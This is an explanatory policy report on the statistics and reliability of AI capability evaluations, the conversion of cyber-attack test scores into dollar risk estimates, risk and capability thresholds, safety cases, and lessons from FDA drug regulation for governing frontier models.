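Statistics is the part of metrology that carries over most easily to AI testing. Suppose a model attempts 200 tasks once each and solves 120, a success rate of 60%. If the tasks are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, the variance of a single result is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The variance of the average is 0.24 / 200 = 0.0012, and its square root, the standard error, is about 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. On a bell curve, 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the middle, so the margin of error is about 6.8 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 67%.

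This formula works badly for very small samples. For Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts, it would give an interval from -9% to 29%, even though a success rate cannot be negative. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using formulas based on the central limit theorem, such as this one, for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

Even with 200 tasks, the interval of 53–67% is often too narrow, because it assumes that the tasks are unrelated. Suppose they come in 40 groups of five, and the tasks in each group share one vulnerable program. A model that solves one task in a group will tend to solve the others. If the correlation between results within a group is 0.5, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3, as if the tester had used only 67 unrelated tasks. The interval widens to 48–72%. The effect can be larger in practice. *evalci* (2026), which introduces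 software for such calculations, cites Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) as finding that standard errors can more than triple when they account for related results.

Repeated runs can lead to a different error. A tester who runs each of the 200 tasks ten times has 2,000 results, and might use 2,000 in the formula and get an interval of 58–62%. That interval is too narrow, because there are still only 200 tasks. Suppose half of the variance of 0.24 comes from some tasks being harder than others, and half from luck on each run. Ten runs cut the second half to a tenth but leave the first unchanged, so the correct variance is (0.12 + 0.012) / 200. This gives an interval of 55–65%, which more runs would barely narrow.

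The result of a single run can depend considerably on luck. Seah and colleagues tested two models repeatedly on sets of hacking tasks. In one set of 79 tasks, one model had mixed results on 57% of the tasks, solving them on some attempts and failing on others, and the other model had mixed results on 49%. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

The right interval also depends on what the tester wants to know. NIST distinguishes between benchmark accuracy, how well a model does on the questions in the test, and generalised accuracy, how well it would do on all questions of the same kind. The intervals calculated so far are for generalised accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, the only uncertainty comes from random variation between runs, and ten runs of each task would give a margin of 1.5 points. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a given test without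 good evidence that they differ on similar questions. A government that wants to know how well a model can hack in general needs the wider interval for generalised accuracy.

AI 800-3 recommends considering a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question and separates luck from lasting differences. It usually gives narrower uncertainty intervals but requires more assumptions. It can also show differences that don't appear in average scores. A group of AI models scored about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging logical arguments, but their answers to the same logic question varied more from run to run.

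The last source of uncertainty is the setup. When institutes in Singapore, Britain and the United States gave one model the same reading test with different prompts, its scores had a standard deviation of about 4.7 points. Adding this spread to the calculation for related tasks gives an interval of 45–75%, though this is very rough because the spread comes from only three results on a different test.

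| How the tester treats the score of 60% | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 200 unrelated tasks, one run each | 53–67% |
| Ten runs each, wrongly counted as 2,000 tasks | 58–62% |
| Ten runs each, counted correctly | 55–65% |
| One run each, with tasks in groups of five | 48–72% |
| Tasks in groups of five, allowing for a different setup | 45–75% |

Careful elicitation widens the interval again because it leaves fewer tasks for the final score. Testers who adjust their prompts until the score stops rising may only have found prompts that suit those particular tasks. Under the network's guidance, testers should use 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and report results from the rest, which they must not look at beforehand. With 200 tasks, that could leave 50. If the model solved 30 of them, the interval would be 46–74%, even if the tasks were all unrelated. The guidance describes the percentages as a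 rule of thumb. The problem would be smaller for a tester with thousands of tasks.

### Why more tasks may not help

Testers usually respond to a wide interval by adding tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) examines 22 tests of AI agents to find out when this works. It focuses on scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its answers into actions. Different models work better with different scaffolds, so changing the scaffold can change which model ranks first.

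Reliability, measured from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between models. As the number of tasks grows, reliability approaches M / (M + S/k), where M is the variance between models, S is the variance caused by different models suiting different scaffolds, and k is the number of scaffolds in the test. If S is half of M, a test with one scaffold can't exceed 0.67, however many tasks it has. Adding a second scaffold raises that limit to 0.8.

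The main dataset included only two or three scaffolds for each test, so most of the scaffold variation in the real tests went unmeasured. Hardy and colleagues found that tests ranked fixed pairs of model and scaffold with a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99. Reliability for ranking the models themselves was between 0.15 and 0.84, and unlimited extra tasks would have added at most about 0.10. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine tests helped much more, raising the projected reliability of a general ranking from 0.44 to 0.75.

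A government can measure a finished product with some confidence, because its developer has already chosen the scaffold. What a stolen model could do is much harder to measure, because the thief will choose a different scaffold.

### What happens at a 90% pass mark

Uncertainty matters most when a decision depends on the score. China's standard for generative AI requires at least 90% of 1,000 sampled outputs to be acceptable. A model that scores exactly 90% has a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points, so its true rate could easily be 88%. A model with a true rate of 89%, which ought to fail, has about a 17% chance of passing by luck. If its developer can try five times with fresh samples, without improving the model, the chance of passing at least once rises to about 60%. These figures assume that the questions are unrelated. Luck would matter more if many questions covered the same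 few subjects.

Metrologists account for measurement uncertainty with a decision rule, which a laboratory sets before it measures. Under ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, a laboratory that declares a pass or fail must state which rule it used. A cautious rule requires the product to clear the limit by a margin. To be 95% confident that a model's true success rate is at least 90%, an assessor should require a score of about 92% on 1,000 outputs, or 94% on 200. The model has to do better on the smaller test because it provides less evidence. For a dangerous ability, where a lower score is better, a cautious rule would require the top of the confidence interval to be below the limit.

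Allowing a margin for chance does not correct for a biased marker. In the fraud and privacy tests, Seah and colleagues compared the verdicts of two AI judges with those of people. The judges disagreed with the people in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. Suppose 12% of a model's outputs are unacceptable and an AI judge misses a fifth of them. The measured rate will be 9.6%, and a model that should fail will pass. Testing ten times as many outputs would only make the assessor more confident in the wrong result, so a person has to check a sample of the judge's verdicts.

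### Face recognition, the best precedent

NIST's face recognition tests are government tests of software that already largely meet these standards. They began in the 1990s, and since 2017 developers have been able to submit software at any time of year. A developer sends a compiled program, and NIST runs it on its own computers with photographs the developer has never seen. Many of the photographs come from government records such as visa applications and police mugshots. NIST publishes the error rates under each developer's name.

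A face recognition program gives each pair of photographs a similarity score, and its user chooses the threshold above which a score counts as a match. Lowering the threshold makes the program more likely to accept a stranger but less likely to reject the right person. NIST compares how often programs reject the right person when each accepts strangers at the same agreed rate, such as one in 1,000. This prevents a developer from making its program look better by moving the threshold.

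The results record progress over many years. With false matches held at one in 1,000, the best software wrongly rejected 79% of pairs of photographs of the same person in 1993, 20% in 2002 and 0.3% in 2010, although part of the gain came from better photographs. The best programs for finding a person in a large database failed in 4% of searches in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. The 2018 test used 26.6 million photographs, enough to measure such small error rates precisely. In 2019 NIST also reported that many programs falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, a difference that an average over everyone would have hidden.

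These tests were easier to build than tests of general models. Each comparison has a right answer, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. The software does one job and takes no instructions, so testers don't have to refine prompts. The government already had millions of suitable photographs that it could not publish, whereas a realistic hacking task can take experts weeks to build. Developers also wanted high scores to show to customers, which they don't want on a test for danger.

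Even so, a good result on passport-style portraits is weak evidence of how well a system will handle blurred images from a street camera. NIST also runs AITE, a new programme of sealed tests for other kinds of AI, and its *AITE FAQ* similarly warns against expecting a model's results on the few existing tasks to carry over to new ones.

### What happened when three institutes ran the same test

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) is the obvious place for comparisons between laboratories. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that the UK took over as coordinator when the network changed its name in December 2025.

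Its first joint exercise came closest to a metrologist's comparison. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested the same open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as it was then called, published their scores on two public tests, one of school maths problems and one of questions about short texts. Some of the questions in the second test can't be answered from the texts, to check whether the model will invent an answer.

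| Institute | Maths problems | Reading test | Prompts for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (at first 89.9%) | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

For the maths problems, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples, but their first results differed by more than five points. After sharing their code and reading the transcripts together, they found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and that their software extracted the final answer differently. Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points after the teams fixed these differences, although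 the model had not changed.

On the reading test, the teams deliberately wrote different prompts, and the American score was 9.4 points above the British one. Metrologists judge whether two laboratories agree by comparing the gap between their results with their combined uncertainty, which here is the square root of 0.4² + 0.3², or 0.5 points. Even if the stated figures are single standard errors and need doubling, the gap is more than nine times the combined uncertainty. The institutes had stated the uncertainty from chance but left out the much larger uncertainty from their own choices. The network sensibly concluded that testers should report a range of scores for different prompts.

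Later exercises involved more countries but compared laboratories less directly. The second tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The published participant lists for the second and third exercises do not include the United States.

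In the third exercise, on AI agents, the members mostly divided up the work. Singapore ran the main fraud and privacy tests for everyone, using the same 156 tasks in each language, and the other institutes translated the tasks and judged the results in their own languages. This kept the setup constant, but the exercise gives little evidence about whether a second laboratory would have got the same scores. Each model was also run only once in each language.

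For the hacking tests, the British, Australian and European teams first agreed on a common setup of ten attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. They then changed one setting at a time. Changing the prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect, and doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. One of the two models did worse when the testers increased the randomness of its answers. These results are more reassuring than those of the first exercise, but the teams tested only two fairly weak models and made only small changes.

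The teams also found faults in the tests. The instructions for one task referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. The models could still have solved these tasks another way, but the faults may have made their scores too low.

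### What it would take to accept another country's result

Metrology institutes have turned comparisons like these into a formal system. In 1999, institutes from 38 countries signed an arrangement to recognise each other's calibration certificates, and many more have joined since. A manufacturer whose gauge has a certificate from NPL does not need a second one from NIST to show that its measurements are sound.

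The institutes earn this recognition through regular comparisons. They send an object, such as a thermometer or a set of weights, from one laboratory to the next. Each laboratory measures it and submits a result, with its uncertainty, before seeing the others' results. If a result looks wrong, the organisers may ask the laboratory to check its arithmetic, but they don't reveal the size or direction of the error. The institutes then publish how far each laboratory's result was from the agreed value. Experts from other institutes also review each laboratory's methods, and a public database lists the measurements it has shown it can make, with the uncertainty of each.

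The AI network has no equivalent. Its guidance and joint exercises do not commit any member to accepting another's result. In the 2024 exercise, Singapore corrected its score after conferring with the others. This was a good way to find mistakes, but a blind comparison would have recorded its original score of 89.9%, which better shows how far apart the institutes' results would have been if they had worked alone. The teams discussed registering their methods in advance next time.

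To recognise one another's results, AI centres would need a written procedure for each test, covering the prompts, tools, token limits and marking. They would also need reference models whose weights and software never change, and they would have to run blind comparisons on these models at least once a year because the methods change so quickly. The uncertainty they state for each result would have to include the effect of the test setup. They would also have to let foreign colleagues inspect their work, which would be difficult for centres that handle company secrets and share findings with security agencies.

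Metrology institutes compare their measurements of a few shared objects, and then trust one another's work on objects that only one of them has measured. AI centres could do the same with open-weight models. Developers will not let an unreleased model pass from one government to the next, but with this arrangement they may not have to. A developer could take a new model to any centre that had shown it could run the test properly, and the other governments could use the result.

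## How does a test result become an estimate of risk?

Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, in 6 of 10 attempts. Even if every government accepted that result, a minister would still want to know how many real companies will lose money because of the model, and how much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. The 60% score is the likelihood that the model completes a test that harms nobody, so it measures neither the likelihood nor the severity of real harm.

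Two models with the same score can also carry very different risks if criminals can download only one of them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, treats capabilities as sources of risk, because harm also depends on what attackers do and how well their targets are defended.

### A worked example with invented numbers

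Analysts turn a test score into an estimate of harm by multiplying a chain of quantities. The example below uses invented numbers for ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment.

| Link in the chain | Central value (invented) | Range (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| People who try one attack in a year | 2,000 | 1,000–4,000 |
| Share of them who turn to the model for help | 30% | 15–60% |
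| Rise in their chance of success | 5 percentage points | 2.5–10 points |
| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $20,000–$2 million |
| Share of the added harm that gets past safeguards | 40% | 20–80% |

Of the 2,000 people, 600 use the model. A rise of 5 percentage points in their success rate gives 30 extra successes, which cost $6 million a year. Safeguards reduce this to $2.4 million a year.

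Multiplying all the low ends gives $15,000, and multiplying the high ends gives $384 million. The estimates for every link are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction, so the realistic range is narrower. If each range is a 90% interval and the errors are unrelated and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the answer is about $160,000 to $35 million. The expected harm, meaning the average over all these possibilities, is about $9 million, because a few very expensive outcomes raise it.

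Most of the uncertainty comes from damage per attack, which accounts for 73% of the variance on the logarithmic scale. Its range spans a factor of 10 either side of the central value, compared with a factor of 2 for each of the other links. Knowing the damage exactly would shrink the estimate's range to between $0.6 million and $9.6 million. Testing a model mostly informs the third link, the rise in the chance of success, and even a perfect test of that link would leave a range of about $180,000 to $32 million.

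The least certain part of the estimate could be different for another harm. For biological weapons, it might be the number of people who try, because so few have.

The calculation also assumes that the links are independent. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models make this assumption and that it is rarely justified. Skilled criminals, for example, are probably better at getting round safeguards and do more damage when they succeed, so multiplying the averages would understate the harm. The calculation also treats the number of people who try as fixed, although a helpful model could tempt new people into crime.

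### From benchmark scores to experts' guesses

Someone has to translate a test score into a rise in the chance of success. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts to do this. The study used five hacking tasks from Cybench that had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve. For each task, the experts imagined a model that could solve that task but nothing harder, and estimated a criminal group's chance of creating working malware with its help.

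The organisers told the experts that the group's chance without a model was 25%. The experts estimated it at 30–35% with the models of the time, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. They disagreed widely, and only seven of them answered every question. The organisers excluded the answers of two experts because those two had misunderstood what they were estimating.

SaferAI, the organisation behind this pilot, then built complete chains for nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) starts by estimating the harm without AI. For ransomware against small firms, it multiplies 10 attackers by 200 attacks each a year, a 6.4% chance of success and $0.8 million in damage per successful attack, which comes to about $102 million a year.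 The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each necessary step, such as breaking in and moving between computers.

Nine experts estimated how AI would change the links in that one chain. Each had to give about 50 estimates with ranges, so the team used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five different experts for all nine chains. On the chain that both the people and the AI estimated, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger than the AI's, in some cases more than ten times as large.

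With the AI's estimates, the models of 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine chains and lowered it in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large firms. The risk fell partly because the AI gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages, so the fall looks more like a fault in the method than a real drop in risk. All four links contributed about equally to the uncertainty, unlike in the invented example, where one dominated. The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

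### Asking about the total instead

A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to multiplying links at all, because the links keep changing one another. If an attack becomes very profitable, many more people will try it, and if victims lose too much, they will improve their defences. The commenter would rather ask experts directly how much damage they expect.

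Halstead and Righetti (2026) tried both methods in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). A worm is malicious software that spreads by itself. The two worst, WannaCry and NotPetya, did about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage in 2017. Both used tools leaked from the US National Security Agency, and Halstead and Righetti conclude that writing such tools is the main thing most hackers can't do. They asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) what would happen if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write such a tool.

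The calculation multiplies attackers' ability, their willingness to attack and the damage. It implies that AI would add roughly $1–10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. For each group of respondents, the top of the 90% interval was 10 to 100 times the bottom.

When asked directly about damage from all worms in 2026, the median expert estimated $15 billion without the new capability and $67 billion with it, while the median superforecaster estimated $10 billion and $33 billion. Halstead and Righetti find the estimates without the capability implausible, because past worms imply only about $1 billion a year. This counts somewhat against the commenter's suggestion. The respondents were more consistent about how much AI would multiply the risk, with answers implying a factor of three to five for both total damage and the chance of a $10 billion attack.

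The survey had only 17 to 21 respondents per round and ended in January 2026, before Mythos Preview. The median expert expected AI to reach this capability in 2031, a date that Halstead and Righetti now consider conservative.

### What 6 out of 10 is worth in dollars

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses The Last Ones in a chain of estimates, having rejected Cybench because the best models already solve about 93% of it. The paper starts with the annual cost of cybercrime without AI, which GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* puts at about $500 billion, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It divides this cost among ten kinds of attack, then estimates how many attacks a model like Mythos Preview would add and how many of those would succeed. For attacks on large companies, it uses the 60% from The Last Ones as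 the success rate.

The result is $67.9 billion of added harm a year if the public can use the model through a programming interface. The low and high estimates of the cost of cybercrime would give $13.6 billion and $135.8 billion.

The test result has little effect on this total. The estimate for a model that never completed The Last Ones would still be $49.9 billion, because most of the estimated harm comes from phishing, fraud and common malware. Chance variation in ten attempts would move the total between roughly $58 billion and $76 billion, a much smaller range than the range due to the cost of cybercrime.

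Anterola and colleagues also estimated the success rate against large companies by multiplying the chances of success at each step in an attack, and got 8.4% instead of 60%. They leave this difference unresolved. Using the lower figure would reduce the total to about $52 billion.

Safeguards make a far larger difference. If only vetted customers could use the model, the estimate would fall to $0.32 billion. But Anterola and colleagues chose the figures for safeguards themselves, as they did for the number of extra attacks, and present them as illustrations. They also leave out any benefit from defenders using AI. If defensive AI prevented half the harm from phishing, fraud and common malware, the total would be $43.1 billion.

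The published estimates are not fully independent. Anterola and colleagues take their method from SaferAI and their figure for the cost of cybercrime from GovAI, so similar results from the three groups would only weakly confirm the estimates.

Some harms don't yet suit this method. Anterola and colleagues tried it on biological weapons and declined to give a numerical estimate. Most tests measure whether a model can help someone choose and plan an attack, but there are no agreed tests for the later stages of preparing and spreading a pathogen. For attacks on the electricity grid, GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* finds no single narrow technical obstacle, so a single capability score would be a poor measure of the risk.

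It would also be hard to check later whether an estimate was right. GovAI considers the data on cybercrime too incomplete to directly show an increase caused by AI. Jackson and colleagues add that as criminals come to use AI routinely, researchers will lose the AI-free baseline they need for comparison.

### How much testing supports a claim about rare failures

Developers sometimes claim that a failure almost never happens. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance is 5%. Setting e^(−np) = 0.05 gives np = ln 20, or about 3, so the upper limit is about 3/n.

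If a model refuses 1,000 dangerous requests out of 1,000, its true failure rate could therefore still be 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 dangerous answers in a million such requests. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) uses the same factor of about 3 (2.99) to calculate how far a self-driving car must travel without a fatal accident. For 99.99% confidence, the factor rises to 9.21.

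In American aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. To support that figure by testing alone, engineers would need three billion flight hours without such a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 340 years to complete them. If one failure happened along the way, engineers would need about 4.7 billion hours in total.

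Limits on failures per hour are even stricter for software that makes many decisions an hour. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) calculates that a system judging ten images a second would have to be right 99.999997% of the time to fail only once in 1,000 hours.

The 3/n rule works only if the trials resemble real use, one trial doesn't affect another, and the system stays the same. AI misuse breaks the first condition because attackers search for prompts that work instead of picking them at random. A thousand refusals of ordinary dangerous requests are therefore weak evidence that the system will refuse a disguised one. Developers also update their models often, and strictly speaking testers must start counting n from zero after each update.

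### Why engineers can claim more than they test

Engineers can support claims of very low failure rates because they analyse the design as well as test it. Suppose an aircraft has three systems for the same job, each of which fails on average once in 1,000 hours. If the failures are independent, all three will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. Testers need roughly 3,000 failure-free hours to support the figure for each system, while testing the combined figure directly would take roughly three billion. The rest of the claim depends on showing that no single fault, such as the loss of a shared power supply, can disable all three at once.

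In fault tree analysis, engineers start from an accident and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. According to Jackson and colleagues, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of this method. A theory of how a structure works also helps. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) notes that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% a decade.

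A trained model is much harder to analyse in this way. Nobody designed its billions of weights to do separate jobs, so engineers can't list its parts and test each one. They also can't list all the ways it might fail, because people use it for many different things.

Multiplying the miss rates of the safeguards around a model underestimates the risk if the safeguards tend to miss the same requests. Suppose two filters each miss 1% of dangerous requests. If their mistakes were independent, only one dangerous request in 10,000 would get through both. But filters trained on similar data may well make the same mistakes, and in the worst case the second filter adds nothing and one in 100 still gets through. Attackers make shared mistakes more likely by searching for wording that fools both filters.

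### Thresholds as a way to act without an estimate

Developers have to decide whether to release a model before anyone can reliably estimate its risk. Most use capability thresholds, under which they will add certain protections if a model can do a certain thing. A risk threshold would limit the harm itself, for example by capping how much a model may raise the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack. Testers can check a capability threshold fairly directly, but a risk threshold is closer to what the public cares about.

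Koessler and colleagues recommend working backwards along the chain, using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. In the invented ransomware example, a government might accept up to $1.2 million of added harm a year. With the other links at their central values, the model could raise criminals' chance of success by up to 2.5 percentage points without exceeding that limit. Experts would estimate which test score corresponds to that rise, and that score would become the capability threshold.

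Companies have mostly skipped the first step. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety policies, and all twelve got less than 25% for defining how much risk the company would accept. Some policies do contain numbers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that xAI's policy refers to events causing more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and that Magic, a company that makes coding models, refers to a tenfold cut in the cost of an attack. California's law defines catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. These numbers describe a severity or a capability but don't set a maximum acceptable likelihood of harm.

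Different thresholds can also lead companies to treat similar models differently. In April 2026 OpenAI decided that GPT-5.5 had reached its "High" threshold for cyber capability and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better on The Last Ones, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. Anthropic could still restrict the model, but outsiders had no written rule to hold the company to.

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum that would require any developer to strengthen its safeguards once a model completed The Last Ones within 100 million tokens. Three days after the proposal, AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 had succeeded once in ten attempts, which would have been enough to trigger the requirement. The rule is easy to check, but a model that just misses the threshold might cross it with a larger token budget. The rule also has to be public, whereas the US government's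 threshold for cyber capability, under Executive Order 14409, is classified.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The developer starts with a claim, for example that a model will not noticeably help amateurs carry out ransomware attacks, and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. Stelling and colleagues distinguish three types of argument for frontier models: that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards prevent harm even if it has the ability, and that the model is unlikely to attempt harm.

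Test results can support part of such an argument. In an example from *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022), a car's software must miss no more than 0.2% of stop signs. Fewer than 149 misses in 100,000 test images would support the claim that it meets this limit, with 99.99% confidence. But the images must be representative of German streets. The test result can't establish that, so the developer has to argue for it separately, which gives a reviewer a specific claim to challenge.

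The standard definition of a safety case, which *Safe AI* (2022) quotes, requires it to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". This suits a stop-sign detector better than a chatbot that people use for thousands of purposes. A safety case also doesn't have to cover every danger, and its author has a reason to leave out the awkward ones. Jackson and colleagues would combine safety cases with risk models. The risk model would supply probabilities for the safety case and give reviewers a list of the ways harm could happen, to check against the developer's argument.

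### Should governments set a numerical limit?

Other regulators do set such limits. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in doing the same for AI. A company that has to meet a limit set in advance can't look at its results and then decide that the risk is acceptable. Regulators could direct safety spending to where it reduces the most harm, and developers could choose their own way of meeting the limit. Governments have the most legitimacy to set the limit, because most of the people who bear the risk are not the company's customers or shareholders.

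The main argument against a limit is that nobody can yet tell whether a model meets it. If a government allowed $50 billion of added cybercrime a year, a publicly available model like Mythos Preview would fail by the estimates of Anterola and colleagues, which put the added cybercrime at $67.9 billion. It would pass if the estimate used the low figure for the cost of cybercrime, or if defenders' use of AI halved the harm from phishing, fraud and common malware. A developer could therefore choose assumptions that let its model pass, and regulators would struggle to prove it wrong even years later.

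A limit on harm also leaves out the benefits of general-purpose models, and someone has to decide how much harm those benefits justify. It isn't obvious how to compare a million small frauds with one attack that shuts down a hospital system, even if they cost the same.

For now, the compromise that Koessler and colleagues suggest seems right. Governments could publish a risk limit and use it to set capability thresholds, without letting a single estimate decide whether a model can be released. They could also require developers to publish every step in their risk estimates, with its range, so that critics could dispute particular numbers. Better incident reporting would help more than another benchmark, because it would show how many people attack and how much damage they do, which no test of a model can measure.

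## What can be taken from medicines regulation?

A medicines regulator has to decide whether a company may sell a new drug before anyone knows how much harm the drug will do. A government that wanted to control the release of frontier models would face much the same problem. Medicines regulators make the company run experiments and keep the drug off the market until the results satisfy them. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation, which they define as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product and uses the results to decide what the firm may do next. Companies run trials to the regulator's standard because they can't sell without its consent, and the trial results give the regulator good grounds for refusing.

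### One new drug, from the laboratory to the pharmacy

Suppose an American company develops a pill for high blood pressure. It first tests the pill on cells and animals to find out which doses are poisonous. It then asks the FDA for permission to try the pill on people, and supplies its test results, manufacturing details and a plan for the trial. The trial can start after 30 days unless the FDA objects.

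Phase 1 usually involves a few dozen healthy volunteers and looks for toxic effects. In phase 2 the company gives the pill to perhaps a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work and at what dose. Phase 3 compares the pill with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, assigned at random to one or the other. The company and the FDA agree beforehand on an end point, the outcome that will count as success. Patients mostly want to avoid strokes, but these take years to count, so the end point may be a fall in blood pressure instead. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a report by the AI Now Institute, an American policy research group, uses the same example to explain such "surrogate" end points.

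The company then submits all its data in a new drug application. FDA reviewers check the analysis, which typically takes most of a year, and inspectors may visit the factory to see whether it can make the same pill every time. If the FDA approves the pill, it approves it for a stated use, with a label that gives the dose and warnings. Doctors may prescribe the pill for other uses, but the company may not promote those uses.

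Trials miss rare side effects. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial has liver failure, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000, by the 3/n rule. That could still mean nearly 1,000 cases among a million users. The company therefore has to report harmful events after the launch, and the FDA searches health records for them. The agency can order further trials, change the label or withdraw its approval.

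Until a drug is approved, the company carries the burden of proof, and if its evidence is inconclusive the drug stays off the market. The start of human trials is a partial exception, because the company may go ahead if the FDA does not object. After approval, the drug stays on sale by default. To withdraw it, the FDA has to produce evidence against it and offer the company a hearing, although the health secretary can suspend it at once if it is an imminent hazard.

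AI Now finds that the FDA's power drops significantly once a drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008. The drugs' makers had promised 85 follow-up studies, and five years later they had completed 26 (31%). The FDA's best remaining leverage is that most drug companies will need its approval for their next product.

### The same steps for a frontier model

| Step for a drug | Who has to prove what | Nearest counterpart for a frontier model, December 2026 |
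|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | The company, that human trials are reasonable | Developers' own tests, largely under their own rules |
| Permission for human trials | The company makes its case, and the FDA has 30 days to object | None. The EU requires notice of the largest models, but developers don't need permission to train them |
| Three trial phases | The company, that the drug is safe and works | Limited early releases and uplift studies, both optional |
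| Review | The company, to the FDA's reviewers | Voluntary testing by AISI and its American counterpart |
| Approval for a stated use | The company | None in Britain or the United States. China's filing system is the closest |
| Factory inspection | The company, that every batch is the same | No routine inspections |
| Monitoring after sale | The company reports harm, and the FDA looks for more | Incident reports under a few laws, such as California's |
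| Withdrawal | The FDA, that it has grounds | The EU can order it. The United States has improvised |

Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model in April 2026 looked a little like an early phase of a drug trial. Posner reports in *It's Time to Regulate Frontier AI the Way We Regulate Drugs* that the company delayed a public release and shared the model with more than 40 organisations, which could use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. But Anthropic chose the participants, could end the exercise at any time, and had not agreed an end point with any regulator.

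In the summer of 2026, after Anthropic widened access to its models Mythos and Claude Fable, the US government forced them off the market, much as a regulator might withdraw a medicine. *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (Londoño, 2026) describes how the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, from using either model. Anthropic could not enforce this and had to shut both models down. Fable came back weeks later with tighter safeguards, after private negotiations. A drug company in the same position could have demanded a hearing. Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that nobody outside knows what made the model too dangerous or what made it safe again.

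### Why Carpenter and Ezell think the fit is poor

A pill contains the same molecule wherever a patient takes it, so the FDA can combine reports from thousands of patients. A frontier model is much harder to define as a product, and to register, because developers and customers keep changing it. Regulators would also have to decide whether evidence about one version applies to another.

A failed drug does little harm if it stays in the laboratory, but an AI model can be dangerous even if it is never released. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether approval would have to start earlier, for example before a large training run. Helen Toner, interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues in an interview on the website of the advocacy group Encode that many of the most worrying risks come from models that companies use internally. She says barriers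 to release would lengthen the time in which only the company can study these models.

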